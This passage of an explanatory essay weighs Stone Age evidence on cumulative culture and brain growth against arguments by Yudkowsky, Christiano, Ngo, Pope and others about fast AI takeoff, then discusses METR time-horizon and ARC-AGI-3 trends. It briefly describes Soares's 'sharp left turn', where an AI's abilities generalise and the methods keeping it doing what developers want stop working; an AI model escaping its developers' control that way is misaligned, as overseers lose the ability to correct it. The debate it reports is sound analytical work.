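| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
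| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. That is around the time our lineage split from the Neanderthals', and both lineages probably inherited the ability. In Paige's dissertation, the tools of Neanderthals and their close relatives took 9 to 13 steps to make, and those of modern humans before 12,000 years ago took 7 to 15.

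The estimated date for the start of cumulative culture depends partly on how far above the baseline a tool has to be. Paige's dissertation found that tools first exceeded the baseline about 1.8 million years ago, when one site had a seven-step sequence, one step more than for chimpanzees' termite sticks. The 2024 study required a statistically significant difference, which did not appear until much later. We can be more confident that cumulative culture existed by the later date, but it may have begun earlier.

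### How sudden was the rise in complexity?

Paige's sample has 12 toolmaking sequences older than about 770,000 years and 44 younger ones. A larger sample is more likely to include an unusually long sequence, so the longest sequences could be longer in the younger group even if toolmaking had not changed. Typical tools almost certainly did become more complex, though, because the median rose from 5 steps before 770,000 years ago to 10 between then and 12,000 years ago, and a larger sample alone should not raise the median.

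It is much less clear when the increase sped up. Paige looked for the most likely date of a single shift from slow to fast accumulation:

| Analysis of the number of steps | 90 per cent range for the shift (years ago) |
|---|---|
| Original data | 740,000–40,000 |
| Allowing for errors in dates and counts | 2.71 million–40,000 |
| Also reducing the number of younger sites | 3.39 million–0 |

The last range covers the entire record, although the most likely dates still fall within the past million years. The evidence that a rise occurred is therefore much better than the evidence that it was sudden.

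Even after the shift, technology advanced too slowly for any toolmaker to notice. When Paige allowed for errors, the highest plausible rate was 7.7 new steps per 100,000 years, or one every 13,000 years (about 500 generations).

Counting steps also doesn't show how they fit together. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* measures a task's complexity by how many levels of subtasks it contains. To strike a good flake, for instance, a toolmaker may first have to prepare the edge, which itself takes several actions. Striking a flake involved four levels in the Oldowan, the earliest widespread toolmaking tradition, and six in the late Acheulean, a later tradition known for hand-axes. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* also finds more levels in Acheulean toolmaking than in Oldowan or chimpanzee tool use. The Acheulean began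 about 1.75 million years ago, so toolmaking may have become more complex in this sense before the number of steps rose clearly above the baseline.

Hominins also made more than stone tools. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates regular bone toolmaking to 1.5 million years ago, controlled fire to at least 780,000 years ago, and wooden spears and structures to at least 400,000 years ago. Wood usually rots, and the oldest spears survived because they lay in waterlogged ground. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that hominins could have used cumulative culture to make ropes, nets or wooden structures before 600,000 years ago without leaving a trace.

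### The human revolution

Symbolic behaviour once seemed the clearest case of sudden change. According to the "human revolution" model, art, ornaments and other modern behaviour appeared almost everywhere at once, about 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Its supporters linked this to a change in the brain and the origin of language. The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed a purely neurological cause, but Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* reports that few colleagues agreed and most experts on the change preferred cultural, social or demographic explanations.

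The model relied heavily on finds from Europe, where modern humans arrived late and brought much of their culture with them. McBrearty and Brooks (2000) argued in *The revolution that wasn't* that the supposedly new behaviours had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at different times and places. Later finds have strengthened their case. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* describes people mixing pigments and piercing shells for ornaments from around 100,000 years ago, and engraving geometric patterns at Blombos Cave in South Africa by around 80,000 years ago. It treats these finds as signs of a fairly recent change in how people thought, so an earlier date does not rule out a sudden change.

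Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence region by region and found no point at which a complete set of modern behaviours appeared. But they also rejected a steady build-up across the continent. Innovations appeared in different regions at different times and lasted for different periods, and for long stretches little accumulated. *Experimentation preceding innovation in a MIS5 Pre-Still Bay layer* (2021) similarly describes new technologies and symbols in southern Africa arising independently in several places before they became fully established.

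This patchiness makes it risky to date an ability from its first appearance in the record. Scerri and Will think people had similar mental abilities throughout but used them differently depending on circumstances. In a 2023 interview on the podcast Many Minds, they discussed changes in population size as a major reason for these differences.

Uneven preservation can also make it look as if a revolution happened when none did. Suppose people made beads equally often before and after 100,000 years ago, and beads survive at one site in 20. If archaeologists have excavated ten sites from the earlier period and 200 from the later one, they should expect to find beads at about ten of the later sites. But they would have a 60 per cent chance of finding none at the earlier sites, in which case beads would seem to have appeared suddenly.

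Gabora and Smith (2018), in *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution*, still think a mental change lies behind the later record, and they consider it the second of two. In their account, about two million years ago larger brains let hominins recall memories at will and build one thought on another. Much later, people became able to switch between focused thinking and free association. Gabora and Smith simulated a society whose members invented actions and copied their neighbours' best ones. The ability to switch improved the actions only if members could already chain thoughts together. The simulation shows that such a sequence could work, but Gabora and Smith describe their account as speculative. The African record fits it no better than it fits Scerri and Will's explanation.

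### Copying and knowledge reinforce each other

Many animals learn from each other, but their knowledge rarely builds up. Human culture works more like a ratchet, because each generation keeps most of what earlier ones discovered and can add to it. This makes accurate copying valuable. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that late Acheulean stone tools, and tools with stone parts fixed to a handle, are very hard to learn to make by watching alone. Paige describes an experiment in which modern people learning to make simple flakes did better the more they were taught through gesture and speech.

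Small improvements in copying matter most for long sequences. Suppose a learner has the same chance of copying each step correctly, and one mistake ruins the tool:

| Chance of copying each step correctly | 3-step tool copied correctly | 18-step tool copied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 15% |
| 99% | 97% | 83% |

The improvement makes the simple tool about a third more likely to be copied correctly, but makes the complex one more than five times as likely. This may help explain why simple toolmaking lasted so long. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between dated Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the knowledge of how to make these tools.

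Better copying can also create pressure for still better copying. Large brains and long childhoods help people learn, but their drawbacks outweigh this benefit unless there is enough worth learning. When a group has more useful knowledge, good learners gain more from their ability and leave more offspring. Their descendants preserve still more knowledge, which further increases the benefit of learning well. We would expect such a loop to produce the acceleration in brain growth that Püschel and colleagues found.

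The evidence for the loop in the Stone Age is mostly indirect. Key examines many possible links between tools and anatomy but repeatedly cannot tell which came first. For instance, a bony projection that stabilizes the hand may have made large Acheulean tools possible, or using those tools may have favoured the projection. Very little Stone Age DNA survives to help settle such cases.

### A tenfold gain from better retention

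A simple model shows how much retention matters. Imagine a community that adds ten useful pieces of knowledge in each generation and forgets a fixed share of what it already had:

next generation's stock = current stock × (1 − share lost) + amount added

The stock stops changing when the community forgets as much as it adds. At that point

stable stock = amount added ÷ share lost

| Share lost per generation | Stable stock |
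|---|---|
| 10% | 10 ÷ 0.10 = 100 |
| 8% | 125 |
| 6% | 167 |
| 4% | 250 |
| 2% | 500 |
| 1% | 10 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000 |

If memory or teaching improves modestly, so that people retain 99 per cent of their knowledge instead of 90 per cent, the loss falls from 10 to 1 per cent and the stable stock of knowledge rises tenfold.

If the loss falls steadily by one percentage point every 25,000 years, it takes 225,000 years to go from 10 to 1 per cent. The stable stock only doubles in the first 125,000 years, from 100 to 200, but it grows from 500 to 1,000 in the last 25,000. The community's actual stock would lag slightly behind. An archaeologist who saw only the results might look for a sudden change in the brain near the end, although biology had changed at the same pace throughout.

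A sudden biological change can also be mistaken for a gradual one, because people living through its effects may see only slow progress. If one mutation cut the loss from 10 to 1 per cent in everyone at once, knowledge would still take time to accumulate. The stock would reach about 190 after ten generations and 670 after 100 generations, or 2,500 years.

The model also shows how the feedback loop could work. A child who retains one percentage point more than other children learns one extra thing in a community with 100 pieces of knowledge, but five extra things in a community with 500. If the extra things are useful, natural selection favours the same improvement in learning more strongly in the community that already knows more. The loss would then fall faster and faster, and the late rise in knowledge would be even steeper.

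A larger stock of knowledge may instead lead to more inventions, because people often invent things by combining what they already know. This assumption produces a threshold. Suppose a community adds 2 per cent of its stock in each generation instead of a fixed ten pieces. Its knowledge shrinks by 1 per cent per generation if it loses 3 per cent, but grows by 1 per cent if it loses 1 per cent, which multiplies it about 145-fold in 500 generations. Knowledge starts to grow once the loss falls below 2 per cent, even without any unusual change in the brain at that point.

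Real communities fit neither version exactly. They lose difficult knowledge more easily, so the share they lose should rise as tools become more complex. This could halt progress for a long time. Paige suggests that some long periods of little change in the stone tool record may be such plateaus. Progress might resume only when longer childhoods, better teaching or some other change made harder skills worth learning.

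### More people or better learners

A larger population can have the same effect as better learning. If 100 people add ten pieces of knowledge in a generation, 1,000 people might add 100. With the loss still at 10 per cent, the stable stock of knowledge would rise from 100 pieces to 1,000, as it did when the loss fell to 1 per cent. Contact between groups could also help, because people can combine ideas from different places and relearn skills that their own group has lost.

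Tools could have become more complex because hominins became better learners, because there were more of them, or because scattered groups came into closer contact. We cannot tell from the tools alone which explanation is right, and this is probably the most serious objection to treating the tool record as a record of the mind. For our own species, Scerri and Will favour population size, structure and contact. They think its scattered populations took many millennia to reach the critical mass needed for culture to accumulate steadily.

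Population size explains the later changes better than the earlier ones. Before 600,000 years ago, brains and tools both changed greatly, so better learning and larger populations could each have played a part. But our ancestors' brains had reached their full size at least 130,000 years ago, before most known beads and engravings were made. If a change in the brain caused the later growth of culture, as Klein proposed, it must have been a change in how the brain was organized.

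## The argument from human evolution to a fast takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has argued since 2008 that the rise of humans gives some reason to expect AI to improve suddenly. His wording has changed over the years, but the argument has four premises:

1. Humans became vastly more capable than other apes in a short time.
2. The biological difference between humans and other apes was small.
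3. Intelligence therefore has thresholds, beyond which small changes bring large gains.
4. AI development will meet such thresholds too.

If all four are true, an AI that looks only slightly better than its predecessor could turn out to be far more capable.

### What Yudkowsky inferred from human evolution

In *Hard takeoff*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence. He imagined a machine that becomes far more powerful once somebody adds the last gear.

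Yudkowsky had good reasons to call the suggestion light. The two lines have been separate long enough for many complex adaptations, so human ability could be the sum of a long series of changes. There also can't literally have been a missing gear, because natural selection doesn't build a machine around a part that doesn't exist yet. Anyone who thinks a few final changes made the difference has to explain what they were. Yudkowsky suggested that the brain might have gained more control over its own workings, or that our ancestors might have become more curious. If curiosity was the key, he would not expect AI to repeat the leap, but would expect AI to be effective at an earlier stage than human evolution suggests. He also acknowledged that none of this may apply to AIs that programmers build.

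On the other side, he pointed to the similar anatomy of human and chimpanzee brains, and to a sudden increase in the sophistication of artefacts a few tens of thousands of years ago. Finds in Africa had already called this increase, known as the "human revolution", into question.

Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff mainly because he thought an AI able to improve its own design would either run out of improvements quickly or accelerate enormously. That argument doesn't depend on human evolution, so refuting the evolutionary argument would not show that takeoff will be slow.

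In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky drew a further argument from the fossil record. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 per cent. If more thinking would bring little benefit, natural selection should favour a slightly smaller brain, freeing energy for something else, such as the immune system. But hominin brains grew, so he inferred that improvements in how the brain worked had made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting.

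This inference is reasonable, but it concerns numbers of offspring, not intelligence as such. Extra brain tissue may have become more valuable because there was more to learn from other people. If so, some of the benefit came from culture, and an AI would not get that benefit from a better design alone.

Yudkowsky also argued that if gains in intelligence had become steadily harder to achieve, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. By comparison, millions of species are poisonous, and none has poison so good that it has taken over the whole niche. But humans did have near-equals in Neanderthals, who had brains about as large as those of modern humans and made stone tools of similar complexity. Humans have no near-equals today partly because all the other hominins died out.

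Hominin brain size seems to have increased faster as evolution went on, which could mean that each improvement made the next one easier. But he conceded that we can't firmly conclude this, because selection for intelligence almost certainly became stronger too.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* took the idea of changing selection much further, arguing that evolution was not selecting for the abilities that make humans powerful. A chimpanzee's success hardly depends on technology, science or accumulated culture. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things may therefore have been possible for a long time without spreading.

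Christiano gave two reasons why evolution could miss such valuable changes. Natural selection doesn't favour a skill because distant descendants will need it. It also acts on individuals, who may gain very little from passing on what they know, even if the group gains a great deal. When a species or its surroundings change, a skill that hardly mattered for ages can quickly become important, and natural selection then improves it rapidly.

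Christiano thinks a process improves gradually at whatever it selects for, while traits it doesn't select for can change abruptly. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expects the usefulness of AI to rise fairly smoothly. The chimpanzee is a poor stand-in for an AI slightly weaker than a human, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight. That jump is weak evidence of how sales grow at a company that has been trying to sell its products all along.

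Christiano added that the prior probability of his explanation limits how much we can learn about intelligence from the human case. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that intelligence has general thresholds, and that such thresholds would make a leap like the human one certain. How far the leap should change their mind depends on how likely it was anyway, for instance because evolution changed what it selected for:

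| Chance of such a leap without general thresholds | Chance of general thresholds, given the leap |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 1% | 96% |

In the 50 per cent row, 20 of every 100 cases have thresholds and a leap. The other 80 have no thresholds, but 40 of them still have a leap. Thresholds therefore account for 20 of the 60 leaps. Much of the later dispute is about which row is right.

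### Yudkowsky's response

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay at length online. Christiano had written that chimpanzees are "nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". Yudkowsky answered that they are nearly useless because they are not general.

Building a nuclear plant requires skills in fields such as physics, chemistry and metallurgy. No animal's ancestors needed these skills, so natural selection could not have selected for them one by one. Yet human brains, which evolved for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, can learn them all. Natural selection adds only a limited number of genes at a time, so Yudkowsky concluded that a fairly small change to an ape's brain can enable it to learn a huge range of subjects. He considered this a fact about how minds can work, regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

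He accepted that AI progress should look at least somewhat different from evolution, since developers are trying to make AI general. He also found it "very plausibly true" that AI would first become general while still weaker than humans. But he denied that this makes takeoff slow, because such a system might improve enormously once its developers gave it 100 times more computing power. He also accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance by pointing out that AI development differs from evolution and then treating smooth progress as the default.

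Yudkowsky is right that human brains can do far more than they evolved to do, and Christiano's reply doesn't explain why. But people mastered those subjects gradually. Our ancestors' brains reached their full size long before anyone discovered nuclear physics, which depends on writing, mathematics and other knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone. Human intelligence is therefore general partly because of culture, and we don't know how much a human brain could do without it.

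Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how one process of improvement overtakes another. Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they were, not when it was already vastly faster. He likewise expected culture to have overtaken biological evolution when the two were equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in hominin history that was.

Nobody can date it, but some Stone Age figures make Christiano's comparison look reasonable. Paige's highest plausible estimate is that toolmaking gained one step every 13,000 years. Yudkowsky calculated in 2013 that a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years, to spread through a population of 500,000. Culture and genes may therefore have changed at broadly similar speeds for much of the Stone Age. The comparison is crude, because many genes can spread at once and a step in toolmaking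 isn't equivalent to a gene, but it gives no sign that culture was vastly faster than evolution from the start.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought Christiano made the stronger argument about chimpanzees. He noted that Yudkowsky recommended reasoning about how AI will work instead of relying on analogies, yet kept returning to the chimpanzee analogy.

### Ngo's two questions

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Christiano's reply depended on two claims: that simple changes would have made apes much better at accumulating culture, and that AI developers will continually pursue all simple but powerful improvements. He was 50 per cent confident in the first claim and 30 per cent confident in the second, but stressed that these figures were very rough.

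To test the claim about apes, Ngo asked why chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills but nothing close to human language or teaching. He considered three explanations:

| Main reason apes lack advanced culture | Ngo's estimate | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It is not very useful without near-human intelligence and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly |
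| Natural selection did not directly favour it | 45% | Christiano's reply is right about evolution |
| It is too complex for less intelligent animals to acquire | 15% | Some abilities could come quickly once others are in place |

Better copying could make culture useful abruptly, because it makes skills last longer. If each learner in a chain has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the first mistake comes on average at the tenth learner. At 95 per cent it comes at the twentieth, so the skill lasts twice as long.

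Natural selection might have failed to favour culture because language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and speakers can lie. Ngo was not fully satisfied with this explanation, because many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar obstacles, perhaps starting among relatives. He still gave the explanation his highest estimate, because he could imagine people breeding chimpanzees with useful cultural skills within a few thousand years.

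These two explanations are hard to separate, because natural selection would not have favoured advanced culture in apes if it was of little use to them. The feedback between learning and knowledge in the human lineage fits both explanations.

Ngo was more doubtful about AI developers. Researchers had overlooked powerful ideas before. For example, much of the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. He also suspected that nobody would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from cultural learning without seeing an example.

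Christiano could reply that overlooked ideas rarely cause sudden jumps in other technologies. Ngo thought AI might be different, because developers set up a training process that determines the details. They don't understand those details well, which makes it easier to miss something important.

The timing of an idea also matters more when computing power is growing quickly. Suppose an idea doubles what a small computer can do but increases what a large one can do tenfold. If researchers find it early, the benefit grows from twofold to tenfold as their computers get larger, whereas if they find it late, they get the tenfold gain at once. Timing makes little difference if extra computing power can replace the idea. Ngo leaned towards thinking that ideas and computing power now reinforce each other, though he was very uncertain.

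His most serious objection was that developers may not be able to select for what they want. They might train an AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, as happened with the language model GPT-3. An important ability could then improve as a side effect, which is how Christiano explains the sudden rise of humans. But Ngo also gave a reason to expect smoother progress. People can do the parts of a job that an AI can't, so an AI with large gaps in its abilities can still be useful, while a wild animal has to do everything itself.

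If the two claims are independent, Ngo's estimates imply only a 15 per cent chance that both are true. But he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the arguments were speculative and covered a small part of what matters. He called Christiano's reply plausible but "far from fully convincing".

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* questions whether selecting for a trait makes progress smooth. Evolution can only take small steps. If small steps made our ancestors much more able, there must be places where a small change adds a lot of intelligence, and a process that selects for intelligence directly should be more likely to find them. A commenter replied that evolution may have started selecting for intelligence only recently and then made continuous progress that was fast by evolutionary standards. The fossil evidence fits this account fairly well, since brains grew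 gradually within species and the growth accelerated.

### A bottleneck in passing on learning

In 2022, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities would suddenly become much more general and the methods that had kept it doing what its developers wanted would stop working. He drew on human evolution, in which natural selection produced brains that then gained abilities far faster than natural selection could add them. Training might likewise produce an AI that improves much faster by its own means than through further training.

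Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributed the human leap to culture instead. Other animals learn throughout their lives, but they pass on only their genes, which natural selection changes slowly. Humans also pass on some of what they learn.

Pope illustrated the effect with a calculation. A brain that makes two small updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning survives in the culture, about 120,000 updates reach the next generation. He concluded that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

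Pope thinks AI training has no comparable bottleneck. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model and keep what it learns, rather than training millions of small models, deleting them all and keeping only a slight change to the design. They usually train the next model from scratch, but it uses far more computing power than the last. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, reusing the computation from all earlier models would add only about 11 per cent to the new model's total.

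Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible, because AIs could do AI research themselves or seek out new training data that makes them more capable. He expects either process to produce a smaller leap than human culture did, because neither would suddenly make learning many times faster.

His calculation can't describe most of prehistory. At 100,000 times the speed of evolution, the 600,000 years since cumulative culture was clearly present would equal 60 billion years of biological change. Yet the longest known toolmaking sequences grew by only 11 steps. Much of what people learn, such as how to walk or recognize a face, is the same in every generation and adds nothing to accumulated knowledge. Early communities probably also lost much of what they knew. Escaping the bottleneck must have taken a long time, with large effects only near the end.

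*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a response to Pope's essay, called part of it misleading about evolutionary history. It quoted his claim that animals' learning is lost when a generation dies. Some animals do pass on what they learn, as songbirds do with their songs, so culture alone can't explain why humans are different. Pope could reply that only humans pass on enough for knowledge to build up. That would leave open why humans came to pass on enough and chimpanzees did not. A change in the brain could be the answer.

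Yudkowsky had considered a similar objection in 2013, that most of the human advantage may have come from sharing knowledge, a gain that a species can make only once. He doubted that humans had already obtained most of this gain, because people still teach each other slowly through speech and writing, while AIs might copy whole skills from one another. He conceded that going from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot. He also thought that records of past growth could hardly settle the matter.

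Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected to Pope's conclusion in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He argued that explaining one leap is no reason to ignore evolution altogether. If civilization had developed through steady gains over millions of years, he reasoned, people would surely change their expectations about AI, so the actual history must count as evidence too.

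Pope answered in a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He thought such a gradual history was almost impossible, because once learning could pass between generations, a leap was bound to follow. In the table of probabilities above, he would choose the top row, where the leap changes nothing. Soares's argument requires a row closer to the bottom. Mowshowitz is right in principle, because the leap is some evidence if a gradual history was possible at all. But if the leap was very likely anyway, it should change our expectations only a little.

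They also disagreed about how closely AI resembles culture. Mowshowitz thought that AIs doing AI research would be much like humans working out how to teach other humans, and that AIs seeking new training data would be like parents and teachers preparing lessons. Pope saw little similarity for research and a moderate amount for data. He added that an AI can teach itself only if it can tell its good results from its bad ones. Telling them apart is easy in chess and mathematical proof but difficult for military strategies and engineering designs.

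### The argument in 2025

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, defended the view that takeoff will be very fast in his 2025 series *Foom & Doom*. He relies more on what the human brain can do than on how quickly humans evolved. People invented language, science and technology without anyone to teach them, so he infers that a fairly simple and very powerful method of learning exists. He expects this method to come from a new kind of AI, not today's language models. He guesses that once such an AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's) might take no more than 30 person-years of further research.

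Byrnes directly challenges Christiano. He thinks that for the new kind of AI, becoming useful at all would be nearly as hard as becoming superintelligent, so developers would see few useful intermediate stages. Human evolution gives this little support. Large brains use a lot of energy, and natural selection would not have kept enlarging them for millions of years unless each stage brought some benefit. But Byrnes's claim is about usefulness in the modern economy, and a brain that helped our ancestors survive on the savannah might not have been capable of economically useful work.

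Yudkowsky and Soares again warned of a sudden rise to superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that they don't know how capable an AI must be to start a chain of better and better successors that ends in superintelligence.

### Testing the premises against the biology

Premise 1, that humans became vastly more capable in a short time, is true by geological standards. But the human lineage had enough generations for many small changes, and the evidence from brains and tools weakens any claim that one sudden change made the difference. Comparing humans with chimpanzees also leaves out the intermediate species, which are all extinct.

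Converting the human timescale into one for AI is even harder. Alexander, who calls the exercise "very very unlikely and forced", compares the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees with the 500 million since the Cambrian explosion. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 was about one year when he wrote. Starting from the origin of life instead would have given about six weeks.

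The evidence on premise 2, that the biological difference was small, is mixed. In its favor, human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts. But human brains are three to four times as large, language depends on several capacities with separate histories, and nobody has identified a small set of changes that explains the rest of the difference. The idea of a last gear therefore has little biological support. Still, human abilities have grown enormously in the past 100,000 years without any known biological change large enough to explain the growth. This contrast between Stone Age people and ourselves is the best evidence that a small biological difference can accompany a huge difference in ability, but culture accounts for most of the difference in ability.

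Premise 3 is better supported for culture than for individual minds. Knowledge can start to build up once people retain enough of it, so a slow improvement in learning could have had sudden effects. We can't tell whether a slightly better brain would be far more capable without culture, because every human we can study grew up with it. Thresholds in other transitions, such as the cell shape at which snowflake yeast began to form much larger clusters, are not evidence about how minds work.

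Fossils and genomes can't show how likely AI development is to meet such thresholds too (premise 4), because that depends on how people build AI. Even if the human lineage crossed a threshold, AI developers might approach it gradually because they have worked on the relevant abilities from the start, as Christiano expects. They might also overlook something simple for years and then gain from it all at once, as Ngo fears.

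## Which features of evolution AI development shares

Evolution and AI development both make many small changes and keep the ones that work. Developers train a neural network by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time to reduce its errors. They don't design its abilities one by one, just as nobody designed the abilities of the human brain. The two processes differ in most other respects. Some of these differences make sudden progress more likely in AI, and others make it less likely.

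| Feature | Evolution | AI development | Pattern it favours in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of selection | Surviving offspring | Success in training, then usefulness to customers | Steady growth, with a burst when the target changes |
| Looking ahead | None | People can plan years ahead | Occasional jumps |
| Passing on gains | Genes and, in humans, culture | Exact copies of models, plus code, data and ideas | Steady growth in ability, bursts in its use |
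| Limiting resources | Mainly food and energy | Chips, electricity, data and money | Steady growth until a resource runs short |
| Product improves the process | Indirectly | Directly, and increasingly | A threshold |

### Targets, plans and copies

Christiano expects smooth progress in whatever AI developers select for, but their target can change too. Language models first learned to predict text. Developers later relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers have aimed this kind of training. Progress did not speed up similarly on another measure, which used a setup that developers had not focused on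 in training, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

This resembles Christiano's own account of human evolution, in which a new target of selection produced a burst of progress. It suggests that AI progress can speed up abruptly even when developers have been trying to make their systems useful all along, and that the speedup may not extend to every ability.

Natural selection can't favor a change for benefits that come only later, but engineers can spend two years on a design that does nothing until they finish it. This means AI development can make jumps that evolution could not. Training itself works without foresight, as natural selection does, because each adjustment only reduces the current error. Planning can also make progress smoother, because developers often try an idea on a small model first, which gives them some warning of what it will do in a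 large one.

AI development is unlikely to repeat our ancestors' slow move towards passing on knowledge without loss, which probably took hundreds of thousands of years. AI started out near that point, because a developer can copy a trained model exactly, so almost nothing need be lost. In the earlier example of a community's knowledge, growth eventually stops because people forget. If nothing were lost, the knowledge would keep growing. Exact copying still allows bursts in the use of AI, because a skill that one model learns can reach millions of users within days.

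Knowledge is less reliably preserved when it passes from one model to another through generated text. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, note that if developers naively train a model on its own output, rare cases tend to disappear from the data, and later rounds of training work less well.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also suggest that language relaxed the energy limit on brain size by letting a group spread its knowledge across many brains. AI companies can enlarge a model by buying more chips, so model size can grow about as steadily as their spending. Data may be harder to buy, because once language models can absorb text faster than people write it, the output of human culture may become the bottleneck.

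### Task lengths that double

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task.

In March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. In a year, a one-hour horizon grows to 3.3 hours at the older rate and 10 hours at the newer rate.

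The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the choice of tasks affects the estimated doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January 2026 revision that doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more. For progress since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. The trend became steeper because the revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, an older model, and raised those for newer models. The November update added still longer tasks.

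But the change of tasks can't explain all of the acceleration. Even on the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days (about 3.6 months). This looks more like a shift to a faster rate around 2024 than a rate that keeps rising, so it fits the earlier description of a burst, though one that has not yet ended.

AI Impacts' formula gives a rough estimate of how far AI moved ahead of the old trend. The time horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, which is up to 4.75 doublings in 20 months. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, that much progress would have taken 33 months, so AI was up to about 13 months ahead.

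AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off is far too high for a technology that improves this quickly. To be ten years ahead of the old trend in November 2026, an AI would have needed a horizon of about a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work. A gain of 13 months could therefore be important even though it is far below the cut-off.

Equal ratios of task length may also not be equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were of nearly the same difficulty for AIs. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon could rise quickly from 3 to 30 minutes without its ability improving unusually fast.

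Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has a fixed unit. One more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature, but one more point on an AI test doesn't always mean the same increase in ability. Tests can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Biologists have the same difficulty measuring complexity.

The doubling time is fairly secure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the reanalysis. The time horizons were less secure, and one plausible kind of error would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

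It is less clear that progress on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Naam thinks tests favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to mark them. Results from METR's newer tasks partly support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

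### Smooth progress on a pass-or-fail test

Scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose much more abruptly than task lengths did. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all the test's environments when it came out in March, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so the score depends partly on the software around the model.

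Such a rise does not require a jump in ability. Suppose a test consists of tasks with 50 steps, and one mistake means failure. An AI begins by getting 16 per cent of steps wrong, and its error rate halves every two months:

chance of passing = (1 − error rate)^50

| Month | Errors per step | Average steps right out of 50 | Tasks passed |
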